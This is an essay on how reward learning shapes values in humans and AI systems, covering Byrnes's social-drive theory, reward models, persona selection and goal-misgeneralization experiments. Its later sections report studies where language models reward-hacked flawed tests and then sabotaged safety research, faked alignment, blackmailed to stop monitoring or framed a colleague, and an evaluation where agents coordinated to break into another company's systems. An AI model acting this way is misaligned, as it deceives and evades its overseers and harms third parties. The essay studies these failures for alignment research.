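Values can be learned and still depend on inheritance. Suppose two people learn by the same rule, and both try parties and quiet evenings with a book. One gets a reward of 3 from a party and 1 from a book, and the other gets the reverse. Their value estimates will move towards these figures, so the first will come to seek company and the second solitude. If an identical twin of either person has the same rewards, the twin will probably develop similar tastes, even if raised in another family, although neither twin inherited a liking for any particular book.

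Byrnes makes this argument in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, and it also explains why parents have less influence than they might expect. They may praise a child for obedience a few times a day, but a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might have 3,000 of them in the same day, each one rewarding. Parents cannot detect these thoughts, let alone punish them.

This account is also consistent with heritability rising with age. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing cannot adopt them before hearing about them. Adults encounter more people and ideas, and have more freedom to choose what suits them. The reward function also changes with age, most obviously at puberty.

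Pope and Turner replied to Miller that they would have expected genes to explain about half of the differences in people's values, and that their theory is about how genes have this effect. The twin studies can't show how, because genes might act through the reward function, but they might also change how fast someone learns or what they notice. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that genes can also affect values through the body, since a small, weak person has more reason to fear violent people.

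Heritability also can't show whether a drive that everyone shares is innate. Genes give nearly all people two legs, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because most exceptions come from accidents. Similarly, low heritability of a value would not show that people learn it without any innate drive.

### Does psychopathy provide a test?

If some people learned normally but had weaker social rewards, their values would show what the reward function contributes. People with psychopathy, who typically feel little guilt or concern for others, might be an example. Byrnes suspects that one group of them has unusually low physiological arousal (for example, their hearts don't race much). In his theory, arousal multiplies the effect of other people's feelings, so low arousal would weaken both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

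Some older experiments support the idea. In 1957 David Lykken published a study in which people had to find the correct lever at each step of a maze, and one of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Those with psychopathic traits learned the correct levers about as well as others but were worse at avoiding the shocks. In 1970 Frank Schmauk varied the punishment and found that psychopathic prisoners were poor at avoiding shocks or an experimenter's disapproval, but learned well when mistakes cost them money. These results are almost exactly what we would expect if psychopathic people learned normally but had different rewards.

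Later results complicate this interpretation. In 1986 Joseph Newman and David Kosson found that psychopathic prisoners avoided losing money as well as other prisoners did when they could only lose it. When they could also win money, they made more mistakes that lost them money than the other prisoners did. The punishment was the same in both cases, so a weaker response to punishment does not explain the difference. The psychopathic prisoners may have paid too much attention to the chance of winning, which would be a difference in how they learned or what they noticed.

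People may also show little concern for others for different reasons. One reader of *Social drives 2* reported feeling almost no empathic concern or guilt, but a very strong wish for approval. As a child, the reader had found other people's distress overwhelming. Byrnes suggested that someone whose sympathy is very painful might learn to shut it out. In that case, a strong social drive would have led to the same apparent coldness as a weak one.

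The evidence from psychopathy fits the claim that social rewards shape values, but it does not separate their effect from the effects of differences in learning, attention and upbringing. People with psychopathy still share most other human drives. An AI whose reward function contained no hunger, pain, loneliness or shame would differ from a typical person in many more ways.

### Where AI rewards come from

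Developers often start from human judgements. People compare two answers and choose the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The standard formula, which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used in 2017 to train agents from human preferences, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model gives a 73% chance that a person would prefer A. If A scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. The score then serves as the language model's reward. OpenAI used this method for the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

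Training a language model with a reward model resembles Approval Reward, since both make human approval rewarding. But in Byrnes's theory, Approval Reward depends on what a person thinks someone else feels, so it continues when nobody is watching. Someone can be ashamed of an undiscovered lie, whereas a language model loses no reward for a lie that the reward model doesn't detect.

Other rewards come from tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained an early version of its reasoning model R1 with one reward for getting the right answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The company avoided using a reward model because the language model might have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A coding task can likewise give a reward if the finished program passes a set of tests. People have no innate drive to pass tests, although they may want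 to pass one for praise, a job, or the pleasure of solving a puzzle, none of which affects the language model's reward.

A third source is a written set of principles. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges which of two answers better fits a principle. These judgements replace some of the human ones used to train a reward model. In 2024 OpenAI described a related method in which a judge model reads the company's safety policies and scores answers against them. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that such rewards are more complex than those of earlier reinforcement learners because another language model has to interpret a long document, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

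Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can write principles that mention honesty or kindness directly, which genes cannot do if Turner is right. But a principle affects training only through the judge's scores. OpenAI hid the model's written reasoning from the judge, because rewarding or punishing the reasoning might have taught the model to make it misleading. In Byrnes's theory, by contrast, human reward can depend on what a person is thinking.

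Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek, for example, added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness at a later stage of training R1. The leading American companies do not publish their training rules or the full reward functions of their current models.

### When a reward model treats means as ends

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might prefer the taste of vegetables, or she might dislike it and eat them for her health. If she dislikes it, an AI assistant that assumed otherwise would cook her more vegetables when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream. The same problem arises with reward models, because people often choose things for what they lead to. In TD learning terms, a reward model may treat a high value estimate as a high reward.

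Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewarding useful steps can produce the worst possible behaviour, although it might seem only to encourage an agent to do the task as a person would. In their example, an agent moves between an ordinary situation with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. From the ordinary situation, it can try to reach the stepping stone, but each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Once there, it can stay or go on to the goal, after which it returns to the ordinary situation.

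Let the goal be worth 100 and each attempt have a 1% chance of success. An agent that always moves on spends most of its time waiting, and its average reward per step is:

0.01 × (100 − 1) / (1 + 2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except the stepping stone, which it gives 5 instead of −1. Under these scores, always moving on earns 0.01 × (100 + 5)/1.02, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. An agent that maximises these scores will stay there for ever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

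The theorem covers reward models that blend the true reward with the value estimate:

blended reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value estimate

The number β measures how much the model confuses means with ends. In the example above, the agent behaves well if β is 2% but not if it is 5%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any β above zero, there are versions of the example where the best policy by the blended reward is the worst by the true one. This happens when the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

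They also show how an ordinary reward model could learn value estimates as if they were rewards. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point, judging each step by both its immediate reward and where it leads. The standard formula for training reward models assumes that people judge only by reward. With unlimited data on enough different steps, the model learns the value estimates instead of the rewards, so β is 100%. If people compare longer sequences, it learns a mixture of the two.

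This could matter for an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist an urge for a minute, then gradually for longer. A reward model trained on transcripts of good therapy might reward the one-minute exercises whether or not they help the patient recover. A cured patient would leave and provide no more reward, so the AI could earn the most reward by repeating the easy exercises and never curing anyone. The developer would probably notice and fix this, but the reward model might overvalue some other step in the treatment.

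The proof applies only to the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding step is easy to repeat, and they know of game-playing agents that got stuck this way. They accept that real reward models are unlikely to be exact blends of reward and value estimates, and leave a more general theorem to future work.

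In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a remedy, which is to reward an agent for progress and take the reward back when that progress is lost. The agent then gets no extra reward for staying at an intermediate step. Homeostatic reward already works this way, because it comes from a fall in drive and not from being at any particular level. Someone who stopped halfway through a meal would get no further reward for being half full.

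Human drives do, however, treat means as ends by the standard of genetic fitness, because food, play and sex are rewarding whether or not they lead to children. If an AI became attached to a means instead of its developer's goal, the mismatch would be similar, but it would matter more because the developer, unlike evolution, intended a particular result.

### Would copied drives work in an AI?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes would leave some human drives out of an AI, such as the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering. Even Sympathy Reward could be disastrous on its own, because a very powerful AI that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might keep everyone permanently drugged. He hopes Approval Reward would counter this by making the AI care what people want and take pride in respecting it.

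He warns that the same drives may not produce the same behaviour in an AI, because people have always had them in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. For example, people's detectors for the presence of another person respond reliably to family members, less consistently to insects, and not to bacteria. In an AI, they might respond to teddy bears, leading it to spend resources on the toys' welfare, or fail to respond to people at all. Experience and social pressure also affect who counts, and an AI would have different experiences and companions.

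Power may matter even more, since Approval Reward might keep people decent only because they are roughly equal in power and can shame one another. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines the shame of getting caught. A far more capable AI might see no realistic chance of getting caught, and so have nothing to hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

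Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time, and presents both sides as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a favourite cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. The optimist suggests that this kind of pride might survive in an AI that had nothing to fear from anyone. The pessimist answers that it probably needs occasional contact with real people who can disapprove, since people often go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need this contact, researchers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in an AI, but the pessimist doubts that they could.

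## How much do starting point, architecture and experience matter?

Even an AI with every human drive would start learning from reward at a different point than a baby does. A newborn has hunger and pain but hardly any model of the world, while a language model gets its first reward only after it has learned to predict a vast amount of human writing. This matters for shard theory, in which reward can only strengthen what is already happening in the learner. The baby had no concept of honesty or of a helpful assistant when it first tasted juice, but a language model starts learning from reward with both, along with concepts of flattery, sabotage and machines that seek reward.

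### How far the starting point carries through

Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for moving far from the model they began with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give the ideal solution to this problem in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

The number β sets how much reward counts compared with staying close to the original model. Z rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

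Suppose two models can either guess or reply "I don't know". A guess earns a reward of 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Before training, the cautious model guesses 10% of the time and the bold one 90%.

| | Cautious model guesses | Bold model guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% |
| After training with β = 1.1 | 25% | 96% |
| After training with β = 7 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Two models that start out different remain quite different after gentle training, even with identical rewards, but after strong training the starting point makes little difference. However, if the original model gives an answer zero probability, no value of β can raise that probability. In practice, an answer the model almost never gives may not come up during training, so it never earns a reward. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends by itself to find a solution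 close to the original model.

Many researchers conclude that reward training mostly selects among things a model can already do. If a pretrained model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and a trained one solves it on 60%, the pretrained model still has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes comparisons by Yue and colleagues in which pretrained models often caught up with trained ones when allowed many attempts. For *Echo Chamber* (2025), researchers pretrained small models on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning then amplified one kind of answer from the mixture and suppressed the others.

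Reward training can apparently also build new abilities from parts that pretraining supplies. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, a small language model was trained with GRPO to simplify logic circuits. Afterwards it could find shortcuts within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024. It also applied them to a pattern that its training had never required. The paper's experiments with other models suggest that such shortcuts emerge only if pretraining has already organised the simple steps into procedures.

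### Does training choose a character?

These experiments concern abilities, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, apply the selection view to character in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict the text of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to represent what the people in it want. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining therefore enables a model to play many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that answers users.

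In the strictest version of this view, which they think goes somewhat too far, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. This would explain why models that Jan Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code in a 2025 study also expressed a wish to harm people when the conversation had nothing to do with code. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to slip in a security flaw. After three such examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asks for the flaw, both kinds of programmer would write it, so the odds do not change. When researchers added such a request to the training examples, the models did not become broadly malicious.

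Studies of models' internal activity also support this view. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of activity corresponding to character traits appeared within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining. Later training changed how the model expressed the traits but did not erase the patterns.

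An experiment with an imaginary coin fits the theory less well. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such pairs, the pretrained version typically gave heads and tails about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the model wrote as the user.

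Marks and colleagues find it plausible that their theory, *the persona selection model*, will stay as useful for explaining future models as it has been so far, but also that it will become much less useful. Much more training after pretraining could give a model aims that do not come from any character, though they did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. A reader commenting on their work cited *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, which predicts that enough reinforcement learning would distort a model's existing character rather than switch it to another.

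### Changing the text and changing the reward

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining by changing the text. They asked models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of imagined situations, such as designing its own successor. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. A model trained on text that included about 1% invented stories and articles about AIs behaving well in similar situations chose it 9% of the time. On questions that the invented documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had learned from the same example conversations and preferences, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model still chose the harmful option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the second.

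Stories about AIs behaving badly had much less effect. They raised the first figure from 45% to 51% and left the second at 40%. After the later training, the model trained on these stories even behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the training documents, each reacting to the text in light of a written set of principles. Models trained on these comments throughout pretraining prioritized truthfulness and justice in moral dilemmas that their training had not targeted. Models trained on the comments only at the end, or not at all, prioritized learning and creativity. The advantage of starting early grew with the amount of training, from about 4 percentage points to 19 on a measure of risky choices.

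The two studies' results conflict on timing, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their stories only in the last tenth of pretraining. Their stories closely resembled many of their test questions, so early exposure may matter more when a value must carry over to unfamiliar situations. Both teams measured a model's preferences among listed options, which may not predict what it would pursue over a long task. Neither team used reinforcement learning afterwards.

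Pretraining can also affect the reward function, so the two are not entirely separate influences on what a model learns. Reward models usually start as language models, and Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same human judgements. In the team's own experiments, removing most of this kind of difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

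Reward can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than one given only the usual training. When all these conversations were about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one that measured cheating on impossible coding tasks. This might be selection too, if rewarding honest medical advice makes an honest character more likely everywhere.

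The size of the effect depends on which differences between answers are rewarded. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that widely used preference data hardly changed the values a model had learned from example conversations, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers used answers whose values differed more, preference training overrode the earlier values. The formula above also implies this, since two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other.

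### Are human values mostly learned from language?

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, has proposed that reward matters less in forming human values. He thinks these values are mostly concepts in language, which people learn much as language models do, by predicting what they hear and read.

In this account, a child who hears a lot of talk about fairness forms the concept because it helps to predict what people will say and do. The child also learns that "fair" goes with "good" and "right", words already linked to praise. Reward learning then attaches value to the concept, and the child develops a habit of thinking in ways that fit it. Once people are fed and safe, their innate drives give them little guidance, so they ask what they should do and answer from what their culture has taught them.

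Millidge thinks this explains why a book can change someone's values, and why political opinions with no logical connection often go together. If people approve of one policy and keep hearing a second mentioned alongside it, they come to associate the two, and some of the approval spreads to the second. He suspected something similar had happened in early versions of ChatGPT, which would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump, because he doubted that anyone had trained it on political songs.

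If Millidge is right, any capable learner that predicts enough human talk about right and wrong will form human concepts of right and wrong. The analogy between people and AI would then depend mainly on prediction during pretraining, which involves no reward, and much less on whether both use TD learning. An AI might even live up to human ideals better than people do, because it lacks the drives that tempt people to abandon them. Millidge calls the proposal speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details, though he thinks its core is true.

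Millidge accepts that an AI could have all these concepts without caring about any of them. He considers learning the concepts the easiest part, and is less sure that reward training reliably makes an AI care about them. In related work, Minder and colleagues found that the values in their pretraining comments reduced risky choices only if the later example conversations expressed the same character.

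Byrnes disagrees with Millidge about where human values come from. He argues that people imitate others because they want to, often out of admiration. For example, if the popular children at school take up skateboarding, others start to want to skateboard. He also argues that no culture is honest merely because nobody in it has ever thought of lying. On this view, social drives influence which parts of a culture a person adopts, whereas pretraining teaches a model to predict admired and despised speakers alike.

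Some kinds of caring also don't require language. Babies become attached to their parents before they can talk, and dogs become attached to their owners. Millidge could reply that he is mainly interested in the values people would want an AI to have, such as justice, which are hard to imagine without language. His proposal is more plausible for such values than for love or loyalty.

### What in an AI corresponds to a human lifetime?

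A language model can learn within a single context, the text it is currently working with, while its connections stay fixed. Llama learned a simple game this way by trial and error. Comparisons between human learning and AI usually match a person's life with an AI's training, but a long context may be a better match for a lifetime, and training for evolution.

Research on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, shows how one kind of learning can produce another. In experiments that Harry Harlow published in 1949, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After six tries they got a new pair. At first they were slow to learn which object hid the food, but after hundreds of pairs they needed only one try. If the first object they chose had no food, they switched to the other.

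Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) explained this kind of learning in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. The prefrontal cortex feeds its activity back into itself, so it can keep track of recent choices and rewards. Over many related tasks, dopamine slowly adjusts the cortex's connections until this activity works as a second, faster learner. In simulations, networks trained this way could still learn new tasks with their connections frozen. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which describes the earlier work on artificial networks, stresses that the second learner can be very different from the first, for example in how fast it learns and how it explores.

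Later recordings from rats are consistent with the idea. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, rats learned a rule for how food sites run out and refill. As they learned it, activity in their prefrontal cortex changed in ways that altered how the cortex learned from rewards. The recordings do not show that dopamine caused the change.

There are at least three ways to match the human side with the AI side:

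| Human side | AI side | Where an AI's values would come from |
|---|---|---|
| A lifetime | A training run | The rewards and experiences in training |
| A lifetime, with evolution before it | One long context, with training before it | What happens in the context, guided by dispositions from training |
| Evolution, followed by a lifetime | The AI research field, followed by a training run | Training, under reward functions that researchers have selected |

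Suppose developers reward an AI for writing programs that pass tests. If training is like learning over a lifetime, the AI may come to care about passing tests or about making programs work, and it will bring the same concern to every job.

If one long job is like a lifetime for an AI, passing tests is more like genetic fitness. In this analogy, training gives the AI something like instincts, and its aims develop as it works. Two copies could end up with different aims, and a short safety test would not reveal what either would want after a month of work.

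AI research may work like evolution, with researchers trying many reward functions and designs and keeping the ones that work. If so, an AI's values could differ from what earned it reward, as people's do, and also from what the researchers wanted. Unlike evolution, which can't intervene during a person's life, researchers can inspect a model and change its rewards partway through training. This may let them keep the AI's values closer to what they intended, but only if they notice what is going wrong.

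The work on the prefrontal cortex supports the second match less than it may seem to, because in Wang and colleagues' theory both kinds of learning happen within one animal's life. Dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex over many tasks, and the prefrontal cortex, which learns faster, handles the current task. A model's context is therefore more like an afternoon of an animal's life than the whole of it. Learning within a context also leaves the model's connections unchanged, whereas a lifetime permanently changes a brain. The match would be better for an AI that worked from the same growing set of notes for months or years.

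A shared learning rule doesn't show which match is right, because learning from reward can happen both during training and within a context. Pope's forecast relies on the first match. Yudkowsky's comparison is closer to the second, in which training is more like evolution. Anyone unsure which match is right should be less confident in either forecast.

### Planning and reflection

Shard theory may fit simple reward learners better than people, who can reflect on what they want. Someone on a diet may see juice and choose water because of something a doctor told them, even if no reward has ever followed that choice. They may later hear that strict diets are unhealthy and change their mind. Conscious thought can connect experiences from different situations, so a person's values need not stay tied to the contexts in which they formed. An AI that reflected like this might make its values more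 consistent. It might also work out what produces its reward and decide to pursue that.

A defender of shard theory can reply that reflection has to start from existing values. The dieter listened to the doctor because they already cared about their health. This is reasonable, but it does not tell us which values would survive reflection. The devaluation experiments show that planning affects how animals act on their desires. For AI, there is reason to suspect that planning and reflection also change the values themselves, but these experiments do not test that.

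The effect of an agent's architecture is even harder to isolate. Shard theory predicts that architecture matters little if the rewards, abilities and experiences are the same. Pet dogs live in human homes without acquiring their owners' values, but they differ from us in their drives and bodies as well as their brains. *Echo Chamber* found that the kind of answer reinforcement learning amplified depended on the model's size. This is evidence that a difference in the network can change what reward strengthens, but it concerns ways of answering mathematical questions, not values.

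### Memory and fixed connections

Once developers release a language model, its connections usually stay fixed. A person who betrays a friend may regret it for years and become more loyal as a result. A model rebuked for something similar can respond while the rebuke is in its context, but it will not remember it afterwards unless it keeps notes. Fixed connections do protect the model, because no single user can permanently corrupt it.

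Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study how memory affects values in *Alignment by Socialization*. Their agent repeatedly chooses between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. It learns to choose each roughly in proportion to how often its environment has rewarded that choice. If people have rewarded following the rule 80 times and finishing the task 20 times, the agent follows the rule about 80% of the time. If developers then reward only the task, it takes 60 more rewards before the agent follows the rule only half the time. If people had given it ten times as many rewards of each kind, it would take 600.

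A limited memory removes this protection. If the agent remembers only its last 100 rewards, each new reward replaces an old one, and about four in five of those old rewards were for good conduct. After about 38 rewards for finishing the task, the agent follows the rule only half the time, no matter how long people trained it beforehand.

Brennan and colleagues ran experiments with small neural networks that also suggest memory matters, but they do not claim that deployed language models work the same way. Minder and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they trained their finished models further on chemistry lessons, the models adhered less to their values. Mixing in a small number of the earlier safety examples restored their adherence. This shows that later training can erode a language model's values, but how fixed connections affect a model after its release remains conjecture.

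### A body, a childhood and equals

Language models have no bodies, but they sometimes write as if they did. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why people crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Training on text can evidently make a model write like someone with a body without giving it hunger or fear of injury. A body might affect values by making people vulnerable and dependent on one another. People born blind still care about others, so at least one large difference in bodily experience doesn't remove that concern, but there is no comparable evidence about having no body at all.

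Children have experiences in a particular order and depend on others for years. The experiments with pretraining text provide some evidence that order matters for language models, though their results differ on how much, and they do not test dependence. A child has little power while its values are forming and gains it gradually, so parents can correct many mistakes before they become dangerous. A language model, by contrast, can go from training to millions of users in a day. This is a reason to suspect that its values will be less well tested than an adult's, but it is not evidence that they will be different.

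Byrnes suspects that roughly equal power helps keep people decent, and a far more capable AI would also lack that equality with people. Copies of an AI can be equals of a kind, but they do not necessarily restrain one another. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some agents refused or held back, and some helped others without gaining anything. Because this was an evaluation and not training, what the agents learned from one another probably did not change the underlying model.

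## What do trained agents turn out to pursue when tested?

The simplest tests of what reward teaches an agent to pursue use video games, because researchers can move the source of the reward and watch where the agent goes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin.

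### Coins, lines and keys

The agent got a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

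A score alone can hide the problem, since an agent running to the end often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment with the same design, in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. A second team, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were. Mazes required more variation. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

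*CoinRun* also describes an agent that used a different learning algorithm and kept learning on levels where the coin had moved, but without any information about reward there. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck at the end. Both agents had learned from the same rewards, so the difference in their aims must have come from the algorithm or the additional experience.

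In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The color and the shape had both preceded every reward in training, so the claim that learners come to value whatever preceded their rewards is too vague to predict which one the agent would pursue.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent treated keys as an end in themselves. It went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys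 it had already collected.

### When the policy and the critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which uses a critic, so they could compare an agent's behavior with the critic's value estimates. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference.

The researchers then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's estimate was highest at the spot just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. An agent that pursued what its critic rated highest would have stopped at that spot, or come back to it after going too far.

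The developers had rewarded the coin, the critic gave high value estimates to the wall, and the policy moved right. All three had led to the same behaviour in training. This is direct evidence against using an agent's value estimates to infer what it pursues, even when prediction errors based on those estimates have trained the policy. The evidence comes from one small network in an unfamiliar situation, so it does not show how often an agent's value estimates fail to match what it pursues.

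The results also support Turner and Yudkowsky's shared view that training an agent on a target may not make the agent pursue it. They don't show that agents avoid pursuing reward itself, because a network that has only seen a cartoon landscape presumably has no concept of reward. The results fit less well with the idea that values form around familiar objects, as the baby's desire for juice does. Shard theory can explain this, since a network doesn't need to recognise coins if they are always next to a wall, but to predict a network's goal with the theory, someone would first have to know which features the network represents.

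This kind of failure could have been predicted without studying people. Langosco and colleagues give two reasons to expect it: a substitute goal may be simpler to learn, and it may provide more frequent signs of progress. Systems that learn without reward make similar mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

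### A maze network with more than one goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues studied the internal workings of one of the maze agents. During training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others.

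The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The model made over a third fewer errors than the constant guess, but it still mispredicted many of the agent's choices.

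One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which can differ from the walking distance because the agent cannot walk through walls. The agent was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers accounted for the number of steps to it. The sight of nearby cheese seemed to activate cheese-seeking, much as the sight of a pouch first activated the baby's reaching in Pope and Turner's story.

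The team then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Partway through, the network holds 128 grids of numbers that roughly correspond to maps of the maze. Eleven of these grids had high numbers where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, the researchers replaced their numbers with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

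They could even redirect the agent by raising one number out of 32,768. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and headed for the place the number represented. This did not work for every destination, and moving the real cheese was more effective, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

These findings fit shard theory's prediction that an agent will have several goals that different contexts activate. They also show that a goal can be a part of a network that researchers can find and change, not just a convenient description of its behaviour. The theory helped researchers decide where to look, but the discovery did not depend on any fact about people. Someone who knew only that the cheese and the corner had both predicted reward in training might have expected the network to learn a mixture of the two. The network has no language and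 a very small world, so the findings are only weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would reconcile its goals.

### When language models learn to cheat

Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the tests that check a program. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on coding tasks whose tests had such flaws. The models learned to cheat, and they also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tasks. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to accept their training.

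Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail, and told it about some ways to cheat. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then tested the models in other situations, including one where a model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law to gain more influence. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than those that had not.

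In some runs, both teams also told the models that only passing the tests mattered and that exploiting flaws was acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but in Jose and Stastny's experiment they scored about the same on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

The learning rule, the scoring of the answers and the kind of behaviour that earned reward all stayed the same, but changing the description changed what else the models learned. If reward only strengthened an action, a sentence about whether the action was acceptable would make little difference. The result fits better with the idea that training strengthens whatever the model was representing when it received the reward, which could be "I am breaking the rules" in one case and "I am doing what they asked" in the other. It also fits Marks and colleagues'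 view that training is evidence about the model's character, because cheating with permission is weak evidence that someone is dishonest.

People also distinguish bluffing in poker from lying, and few would expect the game to make a player dishonest at home. But the model may resemble people here because it learned from their writing, in which cheating often goes with other kinds of wrongdoing. Jose and Stastny trained Llama with GRPO, which does not use a TD error.

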